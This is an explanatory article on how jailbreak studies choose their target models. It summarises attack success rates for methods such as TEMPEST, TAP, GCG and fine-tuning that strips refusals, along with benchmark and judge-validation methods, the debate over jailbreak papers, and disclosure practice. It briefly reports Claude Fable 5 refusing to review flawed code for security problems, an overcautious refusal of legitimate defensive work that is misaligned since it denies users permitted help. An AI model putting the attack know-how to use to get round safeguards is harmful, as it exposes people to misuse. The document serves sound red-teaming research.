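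| Attacks rebuilt for each target | Kept working | TEMPEST succeeded on 42% to 100% of requests to ten models in December 2025. TAP succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on three Claude models in 2026 | TAP with its original settings never succeeded on GPT-5.1 | Strong that these attacks still work. Moderate on how far they have declined, because attacker models and judges changed |
| Retraining or editing open-weight models | Kept working | Ten examples raised harmful replies from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama-2-7B-chat in 2023. OpenAI's retraining cut GPT-OSS-120B's refusals to nearly zero in 2025 | Removing dangerous material before training can limit what a retrained model knows | Strong up to the size of GPT-OSS-120B. Little evidence for larger models |

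## How to choose target models for a jailbreak study

Researchers have kept testing jailbreaks on Vicuna and Llama 2 long after newer models replaced them, mostly for practical reasons. With an open-weight model, they can inspect its internals, retrain it, and repeat a test years later on the same parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters also runs on a single graphics card.

Limited computing power can sometimes favour commercial models, though. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around US criminal law, sent 241,920 queries to 16 models. To save computing power, it left PAIR and TAP out of its main tests on open-weight models and ran them instead on commercial models such as GPT and Gemini, because more people use those.

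Researchers also want results they can compare with earlier papers. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) used Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3 because they were influential and widely adopted. *AttnGCG* (2024), which modifies the GCG suffix search, left Vicuna out of its main results because the model lacked specific safety training, but still tested it because it was widely used. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) used a typical set of targets, testing five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and transfer to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

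Shared software makes wider testing possible. According to *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), the EasyJailbreak toolkit covers 10 models, HarmBench 33 and PandaGuard 49. But such software goes out of date. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 jailbreak benchmarks published before November 2024 and found that only a third ran without changes to the code. Across a wider set of 31 safety benchmarks, papers whose code ran as supplied gained citations faster than papers with no accessible code. Researchers may keep reusing an old set of models partly because the software for testing them still works.

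Commercial models bring other difficulties. Their terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and outsiders can't repeat a test on an old version once the provider withdraws it. Even a current version can change during a study. In *AttnGCG*, suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-chat scored 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro before 14 May 2024. The result was different on the updated service, and the paper reports the later result.

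*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, summarises HarmBench's results as suggesting that robustness is independent of model size. Even if that is true, a small model isn't a good substitute for a large one. Two models of the same size can still differ greatly in robustness, so one model's result is a poor guide to any other's.

Outdated test models are common outside jailbreak research too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, coding, law, education and science. It measured ability on an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

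That gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give a test date and the study had to estimate one. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

### The debate over jailbreak papers

Javier Rando, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks most new jailbreak papers are not worth writing, whichever models they use. His *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) compares the field to ImageNet, a competition in which teams tried to classify pictures slightly more accurately. He thinks too many papers make a small change to a known attack and report a success rate a few points higher on models already known to be vulnerable.

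Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a software flaw that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. After the first well-known paper on exploiting the flaw, the influential work found fundamentally new ways to exploit it or defend against it, and security researchers did not publish hundreds of minor variations.

The post also advises researchers to attack systems whose developers trained them to resist jailbreaks, using requests that the developers' policies forbid, because other findings probably won't transfer. Vicuna doesn't meet these criteria. Rando makes an exception for work on new kinds of product, such as AI agents, which may have new weaknesses.

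In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the field can't tell whether it is making progress. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers had a precisely defined problem. An attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Jailbreak research has no agreed definition of a harmful answer and no limit on what an attacker may write. Commercial systems also combine several defences and change without notice, so outsiders often can't tell what stopped an attack or repeat the test later.

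They accept studying attacks either to expose weaknesses in systems that people use or to advance scientific understanding, and they want each paper to state its purpose and be judged by it. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, even if the problems are artificial. Small open models suit this work well because a researcher can control every part of the experiment, but these models are much less suitable for exposing weaknesses in products unless people use them.

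Rando and colleagues concede that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Later evidence is more mixed. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, though at least one company had made universal jailbreaks for biological misuse much harder to find.

*Do not write jailbreak papers*, the ICLR Blogposts version of Rando's post, includes objections from colleagues. Some pointed out that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. Others argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees with the second point but thinks people should work on more promising problems whenever possible, because their work may make more difference there.

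Yuan and colleagues ruled out invented letter codes in 2023, but Rivasseau's 2026 tests succeeded with them. Trying the old idea on new models corrected an outdated conclusion. This suggests a further objection to Rando's advice against proposing new encodings, which Rando gives because researchers already know that encodings can work.

This is a good argument for retesting old attacks, but a weak one for publishing another variation tested on the same old models. Rando might agree, since the post describes jailbreaks as tools for evaluating safeguards and notes that researchers still use the original GCG for this rather than its slightly improved successors.

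### Matching the target to the claim

The right target depends on what the study is trying to show.

| Claim | Targets needed | What a result on one small model can support |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism explains why an attack works | Open-weight models from several developers | The mechanism operates in that model |
| One attack method is stronger than another | Several models that refuse plain requests and that neither method breaks every time | One method did better on that model, with that number of tries |
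| A product is safe | The current product, including its filters | Almost nothing, unless the product runs that model |
| Models are becoming more resistant | Dated versions from the same developers, tested in the same way | Whether the test itself has changed |

Small models are often the best choice available for studying mechanisms, and variety matters more than size. *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (2024) looked for internal patterns connected with refusal in eight open chat models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Yi. A pattern that appears in models from several developers is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training. But outsiders usually can't test whether it also appears in a closed frontier model.

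Defences that use a model's internals should be tested on an equally varied set of models. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of such defences and external filters, found that GradientCuff, which uses internals, worked well against a multi-turn attack on Llama 3 but lost this advantage on Vicuna-13B. *SoK* attributes the loss to the defence's reliance on the model's safety training, which is weaker in Vicuna. The external filter GuardReasoner did well on both models because it depends much less on the model it protects.

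To compare two jailbreak methods, a researcher needs a target model on which their success rates have room to differ. In the *AttnGCG* tests, the original GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and AttnGCG 99%, which left little room for improvement. On GPT-4o, suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded only 2% of the time with GCG and 1% with AttnGCG. Neither comparison helps much in deciding which method is better.

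The ranking can also depend on how many tries each method gets. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that repeatedly rewrites the request with DeepInception, which hides it in layers of fiction. On Vicuna, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. They then allowed each method at most five replies per request, which meant fewer for rewriting and more for DeepInception. Rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The change also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

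One convincing success against the whole system is enough to show that a product is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires much more evidence, including tests with attackers who can adapt.

Old open-weight models can serve as a fixed reference in studies of trends over time because their parameters never change. If a team repeats its 2024 test in 2026 and the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat rises from 10% to 30%, the model can't be the cause. The team should look for a change in the judge, the settings or the attack before believing any change it sees in newer models.

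### Checks before drawing a conclusion

A few checks would prevent most of the mistakes described in earlier sections:

- Use models from at least two or three developers, with different release dates. Several sizes of Llama 2 mostly repeat one company's training choices.
- Include at least one current frontier model if the conclusion is about frontier models. In December 2026 that means a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.
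- Send the harmful requests without the attack, with the same number of tries. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, with the language model Qwen3 as judge, Vicuna answered 24% of the requests this way. Llama-2-7B-chat answered none when asked once, but when the team asked each question 100 times, it answered 50% at least once.
- Put harmless questions in the same disguise or format as the attack, and check that the model can answer them. If it can't, a low success rate may only show that the model was confused.
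- Use a recent and capable attacker model for any method that needs one. Otherwise a weak attacker can make an old method look finished.
- Check the judge against human labels on replies from every model in the study, since its errors may differ between them.
- Record the exact version, the test date and settings such as reasoning.
- Plan a retest, and publish enough detail for other people to run it.

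Many papers omit even the simplest of these details. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test date. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such details and want journals and funders to require it.

Testing models without an attack can also rule out some targets. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) excluded the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B because it failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench requests even without an attack. They also rewrote or dropped test questions until all of their target models refused the 180 main ones, which makes it much easier to credit a later success on those questions to the attack.

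The same team gave its judge a list of specific details that a useful answer to each question would contain, 4.3 on average. An attack's score was the average share of these details that appeared in the replies. The best of ten attacks scored only about 30%, although some of the ten had scored over 90% in earlier tests. This doesn't mean that the best attack failed on 70% of the questions, since a reply could contain some of the details and not others. The lists also make the judge's decisions easier to check, and different judge models agreed much more closely when they used them.

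Human labels also let a researcher correct a measured success rate. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

m = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (m − f) / (s − f).

With s = 80% and f = 5%, a measured rate of 35% implies a true rate of 40%, and a measured rate of 5% implies a true rate of zero, because the judge's false alarms alone would produce it. The correction works only if s and f are right for the model and attack being tested.

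*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications on generative AI, found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. It recommends keeping the old measurements as history and updating only the claims that depend on current systems. For example, when Google releases another model, researchers need to retest a claim that suffixes don't threaten the latest Gemini, but not a finding about how suffixes affect Gemma2-2B. Fang and colleagues' public leaderboard, where researchers can submit new attacks to run under the same procedure as the old ones, should make such updates easier.

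### A worked example

Suppose a researcher invents a way to disguise harmful requests and tries it on Model A, a small open-weight model. It fails on all 50 requests. This result may not be enough to conclude that the attack doesn't work.

Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives

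p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 6%. If no request succeeds, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 requests.

The researcher then adds Model B, a small model from another developer, and Model C, a current frontier model. All three also get the harmful requests without the disguise and 50 harmless questions with it. These are the invented results:

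| | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Model B | 3 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Model C | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The results for Model B overturn the first conclusion, because they show that the attack clearly can work. The disguise raises Model B's rate from 6% to 40%, and with 50 requests the true rate with the disguise is probably between about 26% and 55%. Averaging the rates for Models A and B would give 20%, which is not close to either model's rate.

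Model A scored zero because it could hardly read the disguise, as its results on the harmless questions show. The test therefore provides almost no information about whether it would refuse. A model that never refused but understood the disguise only 2% of the time would still score zero on 50 requests more than a third of the time. A more capable version of Model A might be quite vulnerable.

Model C has the same score as Model A for a different reason. It read the disguise well and still gave no harmful answers, so either the model refused or a filter stopped the exchange. That is evidence of resistance, but the limit of about 6% applies here too, so an attacker with many requests could still get some harmful answers. An attacker who adapted the disguise to Model C might get more.

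If the researcher had tested only Model A, they would have reported a failed attack. After testing all three models, they can fairly conclude that the attack works on at least one model that can read the disguise, and that one frontier model resisted this version on the test date.

### Access and disclosure

The choice of target also affects what a researcher should do with a successful attack. The company behind a closed product can fix a weakness before the details become public, so it makes sense to report it privately first and agree on a publication date. The published study should state the model version and when it was tested, because other people may be unable to reproduce the attack after the fix. Telling the developer of an open-weight model may improve the next release, but it doesn't protect the copies people already have.

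Researchers can also publish more than a replication needs. Chu, Shen and colleagues found suitable ethical guidance in only 6% of the safety benchmarks they examined. JailbreakBench's public files contained 1,803 replies from jailbroken models. Other researchers need some such replies to check a judge, but benchmark developers can restrict access to them. The *GuidedBench* team, for example, planned to require registration and approval for its dataset.

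A company may ban the accounts of people who test its systems without an invitation, because their messages can look just like an attacker's. Breaking the terms of use could also expose them to legal action. Reward programmes such as Anthropic's reduce these risks by giving participants permission, but the company decides who takes part and what they may test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in 2026 that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues warn that keeping researchers from examining systems closely has contributed to serious breaches in other areas of computer security.

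A 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on the way researchers describe a finding. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a reported jailbreak led the US government to place the model under export controls. Kate Moussouris, a specialist in reporting security flaws, confirmed that Fable 5 had refused to review flawed code for security problems but had repaired the flaws when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The researchers had then taken several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing the fixes.

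Moussouris called the government's response absurd because fixing security flaws is one of the most important things a coding model does, and argued that the controls harmed American cyber defence. The model gave help it had first refused, so the finding fits a literal definition of a jailbreak. Whether it showed a dangerous weakness depends on how much the answers would help an attacker, which a success rate alone doesn't measure.
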